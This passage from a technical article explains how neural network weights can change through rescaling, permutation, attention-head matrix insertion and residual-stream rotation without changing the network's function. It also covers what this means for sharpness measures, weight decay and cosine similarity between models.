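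Their theorem has two main conditions. Each region between folds must have its own linear function, so that every fold shows in the output, and the folds of any two connected units must cross. Apart from a negligible set of exceptions, the folds then determine the architecture and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and rescaling. Rescaling works as it did for f(x) = abx, except that the factor must be positive and also multiplies the unit's bias.

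Rolnick and Körding also tested the method on small networks, including some they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. It recovered first-layer weights very accurately. In the second layer it sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights, which they expected, because the function doesn't always determine every weight. For example, consider a second-layer unit that computes

ReLU(ReLU(−x) + w·ReLU(x) − 1)

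When the weight w is zero or negative, the first-layer unit ReLU(x) and this second-layer unit are never active on the same input. If x is negative, w multiplies zero. If x is positive, the second-layer unit outputs zero. Changing w from −1 to −1,000 therefore has no effect on the function.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call any such freedom beyond reordering and positive rescaling a "hidden symmetry". They describe three other ways one can arise. A unit may never be active. A later ReLU may output zero throughout a region, erasing the detail that earlier units created there. Or the activations of a layer may all lie in a plane, in which case tilting the next unit's boundary around its intersection with that plane does not change any output.

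Several theorems establish that ReLU networks without hidden symmetries exist. They differ in the architectures they cover:

- Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, require that no layer is wider than the one before it, that every hidden layer has at least two units and that there is one output. For each such architecture they construct a network whose function determines its parameters up to reordering and rescaling. The comparison covers only "general" networks of the same architecture, a class that leaves out certain degenerate cases but includes almost all networks.
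- Grigsby and colleagues require that no layer is narrower than the input. In that case, networks without hidden symmetries fill a region of nonzero volume in parameter space.
- Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, require only that the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two. They also compare the network with all others of its architecture, degenerate ones included.

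None of these theorems implies that any particular trained network has no hidden symmetries. In every architecture with two or more hidden layers, networks with hidden symmetries also fill a region of parameter space with nonzero volume.

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are at initialisation. For each of several architectures, they drew 5,000 random networks and counted the independent ways in which small parameter changes could alter the function. The maximum is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each unit can be rescaled without changing the function. A network with a count below this maximum has a continuous hidden symmetry.

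| Width of input and hidden layers | Networks at the maximum, 3 hidden layers | Networks at the maximum, 5 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries were more common in deeper networks. In wider networks, they were rarer when the input dimension grew along with the hidden layers, but slightly more common when it stayed at five. The count may underestimate the true number of directions but can't overestimate it, though the researchers found that their conclusions didn't depend on how many test inputs they used. The networks were very small and untrained, so the percentages don't carry over to large trained ones.

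Even a network with no unnecessary units can compute the same function with different weights. If one of Sussmann's tanh networks cannot be shrunk without changing its function, its weights are unique up to swaps and flips. However, Grillo and Montúfar constructed deep ReLU networks from which no unit can be removed, yet whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the function. These networks also fill an open region of parameter space.

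The freedom may not be visible in any one part of the network either. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, built networks in which the function of every pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights, but the function of the whole network does not determine the weights. They also described all the equivalent parameter settings for typical "bottleneck" networks with two hidden layers, which gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two such networks compute the same function.

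ReLU networks with a single hidden layer are simpler. For typical parameters, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries, but there are exceptions even when every unit is necessary. The function

ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

is a triangular bump of height 1. Reversing the sign of every incoming weight and bias gives ReLU(−x − 1) − 2ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x), which is the same bump. Reordering and positive rescaling can't turn one version into the other, because neither changes the sign of an incoming weight.

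### Spare units

Practitioners usually train networks with more units than the task needs, and the spare units allow many more parameter settings that compute the same function. Şimşek and co-authors in 2021 and Martinelli and co-authors in 2024 catalogued these settings for networks with one hidden layer, and Theiss and colleagues refined their lists.

Replacing a hidden unit with several copies of itself leaves the network's output unchanged if the copies' outgoing weights sum to the original weight. For example, two copies with outgoing weights of 1 and 1 can replace a unit with an outgoing weight of 2, and so can two copies with weights of 101 and −99. These two arrangements are about 141 apart, and swapping the copies brings them no closer. An unpenalised loss is the same for every such split.

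Units can also cancel. Two units with identical incoming weights and biases and outgoing weights of 5 and −5 contribute nothing, whatever their shared incoming weights are. Cancelling is possible even between units with different folds. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, a pair of opposed ReLU units acts as a linear function, and several linear functions can add up to zero or to a constant that the output bias absorbs. For example, the four units in

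ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1)

together produce −1 for every x.

Theiss and colleagues derived an exact test that covers all these cases for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It splits each unit's activation into ½|z|, which creates a fold, and ½z, which is linear. For each fold, the test multiplies the length of each unit's incoming weight vector, bias included, by the unit's outgoing weight, and adds the products for all units that share the fold. Two networks are equivalent under the catalogued symmetries exactly when both these totals and the sums of the linear parts agree. Duplicates share one total, and a cancelling pair has a total of zero. Because the test compares sums instead of individual weights, it also works for networks of different widths.

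In any layer after the first, a ReLU unit receives only non-negative inputs from the ReLU units below. If its weights and bias are all negative, it always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the network's output. More commonly, a unit outputs zero on all the training data but might output a non-zero value on other inputs.

Inactive units can carry information about a model's origin. A ReLU unit that is inactive on every training example receives no gradient. If it stays inactive throughout training, plain gradient descent without weight decay leaves its weights at their initial values. The weights of a unit that is inactive throughout two runs will therefore match if the runs share an initialisation and differ otherwise, regardless of what the models learned.

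Spare units also change the shape of the set of equivalent parameters. For an irreducible tanh network with one hidden layer of n units, the 2ⁿn! equivalent settings are isolated points. Suppose instead that one unit, B, is blank, with an outgoing weight of zero. B's incoming weight and bias have no effect, so one can change them gradually until they match those of another unit, A. One can then shift A's outgoing weight gradually to B, keeping the sum of the two outgoing weights constant, until A is blank. Repeating these steps can put the units in any order without changing the function at any point.

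Farrugia-Roberts proved that in a reducible network of this kind, a path of straight segments joins any two parameter settings that compute the same function, and the function stays the same along the path. If at least half of the units are redundant, seven segments are always enough. According to Zhao and colleagues, Şimşek and co-authors showed a similar result, that one extra unit per layer is enough to connect the permuted copies of a minimal network. So two networks can have a high loss barrier on the straight line between them and still be joined by another path on which the function never changes.

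Exact duplicates and cancellations are vanishingly rare in tanh networks with randomly chosen parameters. Farrugia-Roberts argues that they may still matter, because training doesn't sample parameters at random and may tend towards simple solutions.

### Nearly equal functions, distant weights

All these theorems assume that two networks compute exactly the same function, which separately trained networks almost never do. To infer anything from the distance between their parameters, we would want networks with nearly equal functions to have nearly equal parameters, at least after choosing the best equivalent version of each. This property is called inverse stability, and it does not hold in general.

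A small example shows how. Take ReLU networks with one input, three hidden units and no output bias, and let h be a small positive number:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − h) − 2ReLU(x − 2h)

g(x) = 2ReLU(−x − 2h) − ReLU(−x − h) − ReLU(−x)

The function f is 0 for negative x, climbs to 3h and stays there. The function g is −3h on the far left, climbs to 0 and stays there. They never differ by more than 3h.

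Each function has three folds, so each of the three units must produce one of them. The incoming weights must all be positive in f, which is zero for all negative x, and negative in g, which is zero for all positive x. Two of f's outgoing weights are positive, but only one of g's is. So however the units are paired, at least one pair has opposite signs in both its incoming and its outgoing weights. In each unit of that pair, the product of the incoming and outgoing weights has absolute value 1, so rescaling can't make both small. That pair alone puts the networks at least √8 (about 2.83) apart for any choice of equivalent parameters, even though with h = 0.001 their outputs never differ by more than 0.003.

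Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs described several such failures for ReLU networks in 2019. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender showed in 2021 that inverse stability fails for all activation functions used in practice. The two functions above have nearly the same values, but f has a slope of 1 or 2 between 0 and 2h, where g is flat. Berner and co-authors found that inverse stability returns for networks with one hidden layer if one restricts the parameters and compares the functions' slopes as well as their values. Agreement on a test set doesn't meet that standard, because it provides no direct evidence about slopes.

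## Rescaling and rotating weights without changing the function

Reordering a network's hidden units produces a finite number of equivalent copies. These all have the same norm, so no two can be farther apart than twice that norm, whereas rescaling can produce equivalent copies that are arbitrarily far apart.

A ReLU unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a contributes a·ReLU(w·x + b) to the next layer. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), and therefore

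(a/c)·ReLU(cw·x + cb) = a·ReLU(w·x + b)

Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by c and dividing the outgoing weight by c leaves the function unchanged. This is the rescaling symmetry. The squared distance between the two versions of the unit is

(c − 1)²(‖w‖² + b²) + (1 − 1/c)²a²

which grows without limit as c becomes very large or very small.

For example, the unit 5·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) has parameters (3, 4, 5). Rescaling with c = 100 gives (300, 400, 0.05), which computes the same function but is 495 away. The parameters (3, 4, −5), which reverse the sign of every output, are only 10 away. Cosine similarity has the same problem. Rescaling with c = 0.01 gives (0.03, 0.04, 500), whose cosine similarity to the c = 100 copy is 0.0002. Positive rescaling never changes the sign of a weight, so the cosine similarity of two copies can't be negative, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

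Each hidden unit has its own factor c, so a layer of 512 ReLU units can be rescaled in 512 independent ways. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) derives the symmetry for any activation function with σ(cz) = c^p σ(z), where multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c requires dividing its outgoing weights by c^p. Squared ReLU has this property with p = 2, but tanh does not have it. Many recent language models use gated layers such as SwiGLU, which multiply each unit's activation by a separate linear function of the input. Multiplying the weights of that linear function by any nonzero number and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged.

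In a network with one hidden layer, we can remove the freedom to rescale by choosing c so that each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. All three copies in the example then become (3, 4, 5). This balanced copy also has the smallest sum of squares, so weight decay pushes the weights towards it.

### Weights in front of a normalisation layer

Batch normalisation, common in image networks, takes a unit's values over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive number multiplies the values, their mean and their standard deviation by the same number, so the result doesn't change and only the direction of the weights matters. Unlike rescaling, this requires no compensating change elsewhere. The incoming weights (3, 4) and (6, 8) are equivalent although they are 5 apart, while (3,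 4) and (4, 3) are 1.41 apart and not equivalent. Zhao and colleagues note in their survey that other kinds of normalisation often have similar scaling symmetries. In practice the invariance is not quite exact, because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Training tends to lengthen such weights. The loss doesn't change along the direction of w, so its gradient g is at right angles to w. By Pythagoras, a plain gradient step with learning rate η gives

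‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

Each step therefore makes w longer, whatever the data. If every step had length 0.01, a vector of length 1 would reach length 2 after 30,000 steps. In practice, growth slows because doubling w halves the gradient, and weight decay shrinks w. Two runs with different learning rates or durations can still end with quite different norms for reasons unrelated to the functions they compute. The norm does affect further training, since a step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one.

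Cosine similarity ignores the length of a single unit's weights, but when computed over a whole layer, it changes if one unit's weights are rescaled relative to the others. Suppose two normalised units have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the first unit's weights by 10 changes the combined list from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (10, 0, 0, 1). The function stays the same, but the cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.77 instead of 1. Scaling each unit's weights to length 1 before comparing them avoids this.

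Layer normalisation works across the units of a layer instead of across examples. If it directly follows a weight matrix, rescaling the whole matrix leaves the function unchanged, but rescaling a single row does not. Most current transformers normalise the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, so scaling one layer's output changes its share of the sum. The normalised values stay the same only if everything that enters the stream, including the token embeddings, is scaled by the same factor. If the model also uses its embeddings to compute the logits, even this uniform scaling changes the predictions.

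### Inserting a matrix into an attention head

Attention heads have a larger freedom than ReLU units. GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, represents each position by a vector x of 768 numbers. Each head multiplies x by a matrix W_Q to get a query q and by a matrix W_K to get a key k, both with 64 entries. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix A and replace W_K with AW_K and W_Q with (A⁻¹)ᵀW_Q. The attention score q·k then becomes

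((A⁻¹)ᵀq)·(Ak) = qᵀA⁻¹Ak = q·k

so A cancels. The scores depend on the two matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K.

The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way. The head averages the vectors W_V x over positions and multiplies the average by the output matrix W_O. Replacing W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹ leaves the product W_O W_V, and hence the output, unchanged for any invertible B. If the model has query, key or value biases, they must change along with their matrices. Attention allows any invertible matrix because no nonlinear function is applied between the queries and keys, or between the values and the output matrix. A ReLU layer allows less freedom because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, so mixing the units would change its output.

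A and B each have 64² = 4,096 free entries, so each head has 8,192 free dimensions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 1,179,648 free dimensions, or about 1% of the model's parameters and 4.2% of its attention weights. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* derives the general fraction for attention weights, 1/(2H) for a layer with H heads of the usual width, so a single full-width head would leave half the weights undetermined.

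Weights that compute the same function can be far apart even though only 1% of the dimensions are free. Multiplying a head's keys by 100 and dividing its queries by 100 leaves the function unchanged, and larger factors work too. Rotations preserve every norm, but the cosine similarity between a head's key matrix and its rotated version is zero on average over all rotations. Rotating all the heads of GPT-2 small, on both the query–key and the value–output side, would make 28 million weights look unrelated to the originals.

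In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) checked the invariance on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Weight changes within the symmetry group preserved the outputs up to rounding error, while changes outside it produced large errors.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem about which weight changes preserve the function of an attention layer on its own. The theorem requires every query, key, value and output matrix to have the full rank its shape allows, and no two heads in a layer to have the same query–key product. Two layers that meet these conditions compute the same function only if reordering heads and inserting invertible matrices turns one into the other. Almost all parameter settings meet the conditions.

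Training can also move the weights along these free directions. As with the softmax shift, a plain gradient has no component along them. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* points out that this doesn't hold for optimisers that add momentum or other terms to the gradient, and small training experiments in the paper confirm that updates can overlap with the free directions. Part of the distance a model travels during training can therefore be movement that doesn't change its function, like the drift of the mean output row under Adam.

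### What rotary encoding and shared heads remove

Adding a position vector to each token's embedding keeps the full freedom, because the addition happens before the query and key matrices act. Rotary encoding removes most of the freedom in the query and key matrices. It rotates pairs of entries in the query and key vectors, with a different rate for each pair. The score between positions m and n becomes qᵀRk, where the rotation R depends on m − n. An inserted matrix and its inverse are now on either side of R, so they cancel only if the matrix commutes with R for every distance between positions.

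Tran and colleagues show that the only matrices with this property rotate and scale each pair separately. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or 64 per head instead of 4,096 in a head of width 64. Rotary encoding doesn't change the values, so the value–output freedom remains. A model with the dimensions of GPT-2 small and rotary encoding would therefore have about 599,000 free dimensions in its attention heads.

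If several query heads share one set of keys and the keys are multiplied by a matrix A, every query head in the group must undo the same A to keep the function unchanged. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves for rotations that this leaves one freely chosen query–key matrix per group instead of one per head, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes the same for values.

The table gives the free dimensions for one attention layer with 32 query heads of width 128.

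| Design | Query–key | Value–output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values, no rotary encoding | 524,288 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |
| Separate keys and values, rotary encoding | 4,096 | 524,288 | 528,384 |
| 8 shared key–value heads, no rotary encoding | 131,072 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| 8 shared key–value heads, rotary encoding | 1,024 | 131,072 | 132,096 |

Many recent open language models combine both, as in the last row. Their weights have far less freedom than in the original design, but more than enough to make the raw distance between separately trained models' value matrices meaningless.

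### Rotating the whole residual stream

The matrices inserted so far affect a single head. In many language models, one can also rotate the residual stream, which changes almost every weight matrix at once.

These models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, and rotation doesn't change length. So without the gains, rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it. For example, the division turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Rotating (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which the division turns into (−1.13, 0.85), the first result rotated by 90 degrees.

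The gains break this symmetry because they scale each coordinate separately. With gains of 2 and 1, the two results become (1.70, 1.13) and (−2.26, 0.85), which are no longer rotations of each other. But the scaled vector goes directly into the next layer's weight matrices, so the gains can be folded into them. Folding multiplies each column of those matrices by the corresponding gain and then sets all the gains to 1, without changing the function.

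After folding, choose any rotation Q and change the weights as follows:

- Multiply every token embedding by Q, along with any position vectors.
- Replace each matrix W that writes to the stream with QW, and multiply its bias by Q if it has one.
- Replace each matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ, including the output matrix that produces the logits.

The stream then holds Qx in place of x. Each reading matrix undoes the rotation, since QᵀQ is the identity, so the rest of the layer receives the same numbers as before. For a stream with 4,096 entries, Q has about 8.4 million degrees of freedom. As with a single head, rotation leaves the norms of the folded matrices unchanged but makes their entries look unrelated to the originals.

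If a model uses the same matrix for token embeddings and logits, folding the last layer's gains into the output matrix makes the embedding and output matrices differ, so the model has to store them separately.

GPT-2 and other older models use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes how this confines the normalised vectors to a sphere within the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1). An arbitrary rotation would tilt that plane. But subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so one can build it into the embeddings and into every matrix that writes to the stream. The entries of the stream then always have a mean of zero, so layer normalisation gives the same result as RMSNorm and the same procedure applies.

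SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al., 2024) rotates real language models in this way to make them smaller. It aligns the coordinates of the residual stream with the directions in which the activations vary most, then deletes the coordinates with the least variation. Only the deletion changes the function. SliceGPT uses a different rotation at each layer, so it must add a matrix to each residual connection to convert between them. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* also adds such matrices to give each layer its own rotation.

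QuaRot (Ashkboos et al., 2024) uses rotation to help models run in 4-bit precision. A few coordinates of the residual stream often have much larger values than the rest, which means all the coordinates have to be rounded in coarse steps. A suitable rotation spreads the large values out, for example by turning (100, 0, 0, 0) into (50, 50, 50, 50). Before rounding, the rotated model computes the same function as the original, but someone who compared the two models' weights without knowing about the rotation could easily conclude that the models had nothing in common.

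*GaugeQuant* learns which rotations suit rounding best. It rotates the values of each key–value head but not the queries and keys, because rotary encoding allows too few rotations there to be useful. It also rotates the hidden units of the feedforward layers, but only part of this rotation can be merged into the weights, so the model has to compute the rest as it runs.

### Learning unknown symmetries

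Researchers derived all of these symmetries by hand, one architecture at a time. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to find them by proposing changes to another network's parameters. Training penalises changes that alter the other network's outputs or don't combine consistently when applied one after another. A further penalty keeps the changes from shrinking to nothing. On small networks, the method recovered the rescaling of ReLU units and the insertion of invertible matrices between linear layers.

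It also found changes that preserve the outputs only on particular inputs. Suppose that on one chosen input, unit A outputs 0.5, unit B outputs 0.8, and A's outgoing weight is 2. Changing A's incoming weights so that it outputs 0.9 raises its contribution from 1.0 to 1.8. Lowering B's outgoing weight by 1 reduces B's contribution by 0.8, which cancels the increase. On other inputs, the two changes generally don't cancel. With k chosen inputs, k units can usually compensate for a change in one other unit, so the weights of a layer with more than k hidden units can always be changed without affecting the outputs on those inputs.

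Zhao and colleagues found such changes in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They trained the method on a fixed passage of 16 tokens and edited a small group of weights in one layer by a median of 0.069%. The logits on that passage changed about 129 times less than under random edits of similar size. Leaving out the compensating part of the edit made the logit change 49 times larger.

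### The dispute over sharp minima

The rescaling symmetry became widely known through an argument about generalisation, which is how well a network performs on data it was not trained on. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had suggested in the 1990s that networks generalise better if they end training in a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away, than in a sharp one, where it rises quickly. Sharpness compares a change in loss with a distance in parameter space, so whatever makes that distance misleading can make sharpness misleading too.

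In the model f(x) = abx, two settings of the weights a and b can compute the same function, yet a step of the same length can change the loss far more from one than from the other. Suppose the correct answer is 4x and the inputs have an average square of 1. The loss, taken as half the mean squared error, is then ½(ab − 4)², and at any minimum its curvature in the steepest direction is a² + b². This curvature is 8 at (2, 2) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.04), although both settings compute 4x. Moving 0.04 away from (2, 2) raises the loss by at most about 0.006, while moving the same distance from (100, 0.04) can raise it by 8.

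Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that ReLU networks have this problem in general. They considered three definitions:

- **Curvature.** Rescaling one layer against the next can make the largest curvature at a minimum as large as one likes, provided it isn't zero in every direction. In deep networks this can work in many directions at once.
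- **The highest loss within a fixed distance.** Shrinking the first layer until its length equals that distance brings a network with a first layer of zeros within reach. That network gives the same output for every input, so its loss is usually high.
- **The volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays nearly constant.** This region stretches along the whole orbit, so its volume is infinite and every minimum counts as equally flat.

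They were unable to show the same for a version of the second definition that uses the highest loss within a random subspace only. They also didn't dispute the evidence that, among the minima training finds, flatter ones tend to generalise better. Their proofs show that flatness, as then defined, can't by itself explain generalisation, because a sharp copy of a network generalises exactly as well as a flat one.

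Most of the replies kept the idea and changed the measure. In 2021, Kwon and co-authors proposed adaptive sharpness, which measures each change to a weight relative to that weight's size. In the toy example, raising a and b by 1% each raises the product by about 2% anywhere on the orbit, so rescaling no longer changes the measured sharpness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure that is unaffected by rescaling layers. It also observes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how closely they track generalisation.

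Adaptive sharpness worked less well for transformers. Andriushchenko and co-authors found inconsistent trends there in 2023. In *Hide & Seek* (2025), da Silva, Dangel and Oore suspected that the cause was the invertible matrices that can be inserted into attention heads without changing the function. Adaptive sharpness corrects for scaling individual weights, but these matrices mix the weights. Their alternative, geodesic sharpness, treats each orbit as a single point and measures the highest loss along the shortest, generally curved, paths between orbits. They had to approximate these paths for transformers.

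They then compared sharpness with the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. The table shows the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the models are in the same order on both measures and −1 if the orders are opposite. For the simple linear networks in the first row, the gap is the test loss. Geodesic sharpness has two values because they tried two ways of measuring length.

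| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simple linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 image transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

Accounting for the symmetries strengthened the correlation in every case, which supports the suspicion. But the sign of the correlation differed between tasks. Flatter language models generalised better, as the original conjecture predicts, while the sharpest image models generalised best. da Silva and colleagues could not explain the difference and accept that it limits the measure's use for prediction. Both ways of measuring length respect the symmetries, so removing the symmetries doesn't by itself determine which distance to use.

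In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) also treats flatness as a property of the orbit rather than of the individual weights. Miyagawa proves that if training with learning rate η and batches of B examples is stable near a minimum, meaning that small deviations don't grow on average, the total curvature there is at most 2B/η. Low curvature limits how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in its input, which, under further assumptions about the data, limits the error on new examples. The theorems cover networks that fit their training data exactly under a squared-error loss. Miyagawa checked the curvature bound on a ReLU network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples, and it held for all 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size.

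## Why regularisation does not leave a single optimum

All the copies of a network in one orbit have the same training loss, but most of them have different weight penalties. Practitioners usually train with weight decay, which in some models leaves a single best copy and so makes weight-space distances meaningful. Networks with hidden layers usually still have more than one best copy, and sometimes more than one best function.

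### Models with exactly one optimum

A regularised optimum is a parameter setting that minimises the training loss plus a penalty on the weights. It is unique if this sum is strictly convex, meaning that its value halfway between any two different points is below the average of its values at those points. If there were two optima, the sum would be lower halfway between them than at either one, so neither would be an optimum.

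Softmax regression with a ridge penalty on all its parameters, including biases, has a single optimum. The cross-entropy is convex in the weights but not strictly convex, because the softmax shift leaves it unchanged. Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² for any positive λ makes the sum strictly convex and fixes the shift. The same holds for a new softmax layer trained on top of a frozen network.

In such a model, two runs with the same data and penalty converge towards the same weights wherever they start. Any distance between two optima must therefore come from differences in the data or the penalty, and it does not indicate the models' origin. Real runs stop a little short of the optimum. If a run's penalised loss is within ε of the minimum, its weights are within √(2ε/λ) of the optimal ones. With ε and λ both equal to 0.0001, the weights can still be up to 1.41 away from the optimum.

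This argument fails for networks with hidden layers. A network and a copy with two hidden units swapped have the same loss and the same penalty. If the penalised loss were strictly convex, averaging their weights would give a network with a lower penalised loss than either, but the average usually computes a different and worse function.

### The toy network with a penalty

The two-parameter network f(x) = abx shows what happens instead. Suppose that the correct answer is 4x and that training minimises

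(ab − 4)²/2 + (a² + b²)/2

At a minimum both derivatives are zero:

(ab − 4)b + a = 0 and (ab − 4)a + b = 0

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b shows that a² = b². If b = −a, the first equation becomes a³ + 5a = 0, and its only real solution is a = 0. If b = a, it becomes a(a² − 3) = 0, so a is 0, √3 or −√3. The penalised loss is 8 at the origin, which is a saddle point, and 3.5 at the two optima, (√3, √3) and (−√3, −√3). The network computes 3x at both optima, but they are 4.90 apart and their cosine similarity is −1.

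The penalty reduces the set of optima from the whole curve ab = 4 to two points. Both are equally sharp, with curvatures 2 and 6, and nothing in the loss distinguishes them. With very small gradient steps, the sign of a + b never changes, so the starting point determines which optimum training reaches. If the starting weights are random and symmetric around zero, half of all pairs of independent runs end 4.90 apart, even though they have learned exactly the same function.

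A stronger penalty can leave a single optimum, but only at the point where the model loses the function it has learned. With the penalty μ(a² + b²)/2, the best product ab is 4 − μ while μ is below 4. Once μ reaches 4, the only optimum is a = b = 0.

### What weight decay removes and what it leaves

Weight decay removes a freedom only if using that freedom changes the sum of the squared weights.

| Freedom | At an optimum with weight decay on all parameters |
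|---|---|
| Softmax shift | Removed: the mean row is zero |
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | Removed: incoming and outgoing weights have equal length |
| Units that cancel or never activate | Removed: they add to the penalty and contribute nothing |
| Inserting an invertible matrix into an attention head | Reduced to rotations and reflections |
| Reordering units, heads or experts | Remains |
| Flipping the signs of a tanh unit | Remains |
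| Splitting a ReLU unit into copies | Remains, if each copy takes a positive share |

Splitting a unit in two can change the parameters without changing the network's output or the sum of squared weights. For example, the balanced unit 5·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), with parameters (3, 4, 5), and a second unit with all weights zero can be replaced by two copies of (3, 4, 5), each multiplied by √½. Each copy contributes half the original output, and the squared weights still add up to 50, but the parameters have moved by 5.41. Dividing the output between the copies in any other proportion also preserves both, so the optima form a continuous curve.

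Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, measured how much an ℓ2 penalty shrinks the set of optima. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, one input and no biases, trained with squared error on inputs of both signs. Such a network computes one straight line for positive inputs and another for negative ones, so two slopes determine its function. Without the penalty, and with a large enough number of hidden units m, the set of optima is unbounded and has 2m − 2 dimensions. The penalty makes the set bounded and reduces it to m − 2 dimensions, provided that it is too weak to force either slope to zero. With 1,000 hidden units, the set shrinks from 1,998 dimensions to 998. All the remaining optima compute the same function and have the same parameter norm.

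Weight decay can also leave no optimum. If a batch normalisation layer follows some weights, scaling them down lowers the penalty without changing the function, so smaller weights are always better. In practice, batch normalisation adds a small constant to its denominator, so shrinking the weights does change the function once they are very small.

### Rotations of a factorised matrix

Take a product of two matrices AB, such as the output and value matrices of an attention head, and let Q be any orthogonal matrix, which means a rotation or a reflection, so that QQᵀ = I. Replacing A with AQ and B with QᵀB leaves the product unchanged, as inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse would. Unlike most such changes, it also leaves the penalty unchanged, because

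‖AQ‖² = trace(AQQᵀAᵀ) = trace(AAᵀ) = ‖A‖²

and the same calculation works for B. So every such Q turns one regularised optimum into another.

Only an orthogonal matrix M keeps AM and M⁻¹B optimal, at least if A and B have full rank. At an optimum, no small change of the form A(I + tS), (I + tS)⁻¹B can lower the penalty, so AᵀA and BBᵀ must equal the same matrix, G. If AM and M⁻¹B are also optimal, the same condition gives PGP = G, where P = MMᵀ. The only positive definite solution is P = I, so M is orthogonal.

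For example, suppose A and B are 2 × 2 matrices and the target for AB is four times the identity. With the same loss and penalty as in the toy network, one optimum is A = B = √3·I. Rotating A by an angle θ and B by −θ gives another optimum with the same product. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights is cos θ, which can take any value from 1 to −1. In an attention head of width 64, the rotations have 2,016 dimensions, compared with 4,096 for all invertible matrices. Weight decay therefore removes only about half of the free dimensions in the heads of a model like GPT-2 small.

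The product of the layers' matrices is usually unique. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, study products of L matrices fitted to a target matrix with squared error and weight decay. They require every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output dimensions. With two matrices, every optimum has the same product for any target. With three or more, this holds for all targets outside a set of measure zero, which a randomly chosen target has probability zero of being in. Outside that set, each layer also has the same norm at every optimum, so comparing norms can't show which optimum a run has reached.

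A network with three weights shows what happens in the exceptional cases. Minimise

(w₁w₂w₃ − 2)² + w₁² + w₂² + w₃²

Setting all three weights to zero gives 4. Setting them all to 1 also gives 1 + 3 = 4, and no other weights give less, so the functions 0 and x are equally good. This tie occurs only when the target is exactly 2, but two almost identical datasets with targets near 2 can have very different optimal functions. The best function is 0 for a target of 1.99 and about 1.015x for a target of 2.01. For any target matrix, Kamber and Parhi also give a critical penalty strength above which the product is zero.

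### Cosine similarities that depend on an arbitrary choice

Penalising the product of the factors, rather than each factor separately, leaves even more optima. If the toy network's penalty were (ab)² instead of a² + b², it would be the same at (1, 3) and (100, 0.03), and a curve of settings would be optimal.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that this affects cosine similarity. They studied linear recommender models, which learn a vector, or embedding, for each item from a table X of users and the items they chose. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, and the rows of B are item embeddings. Many people use the cosine similarity between two rows of B to measure how alike the two items are.

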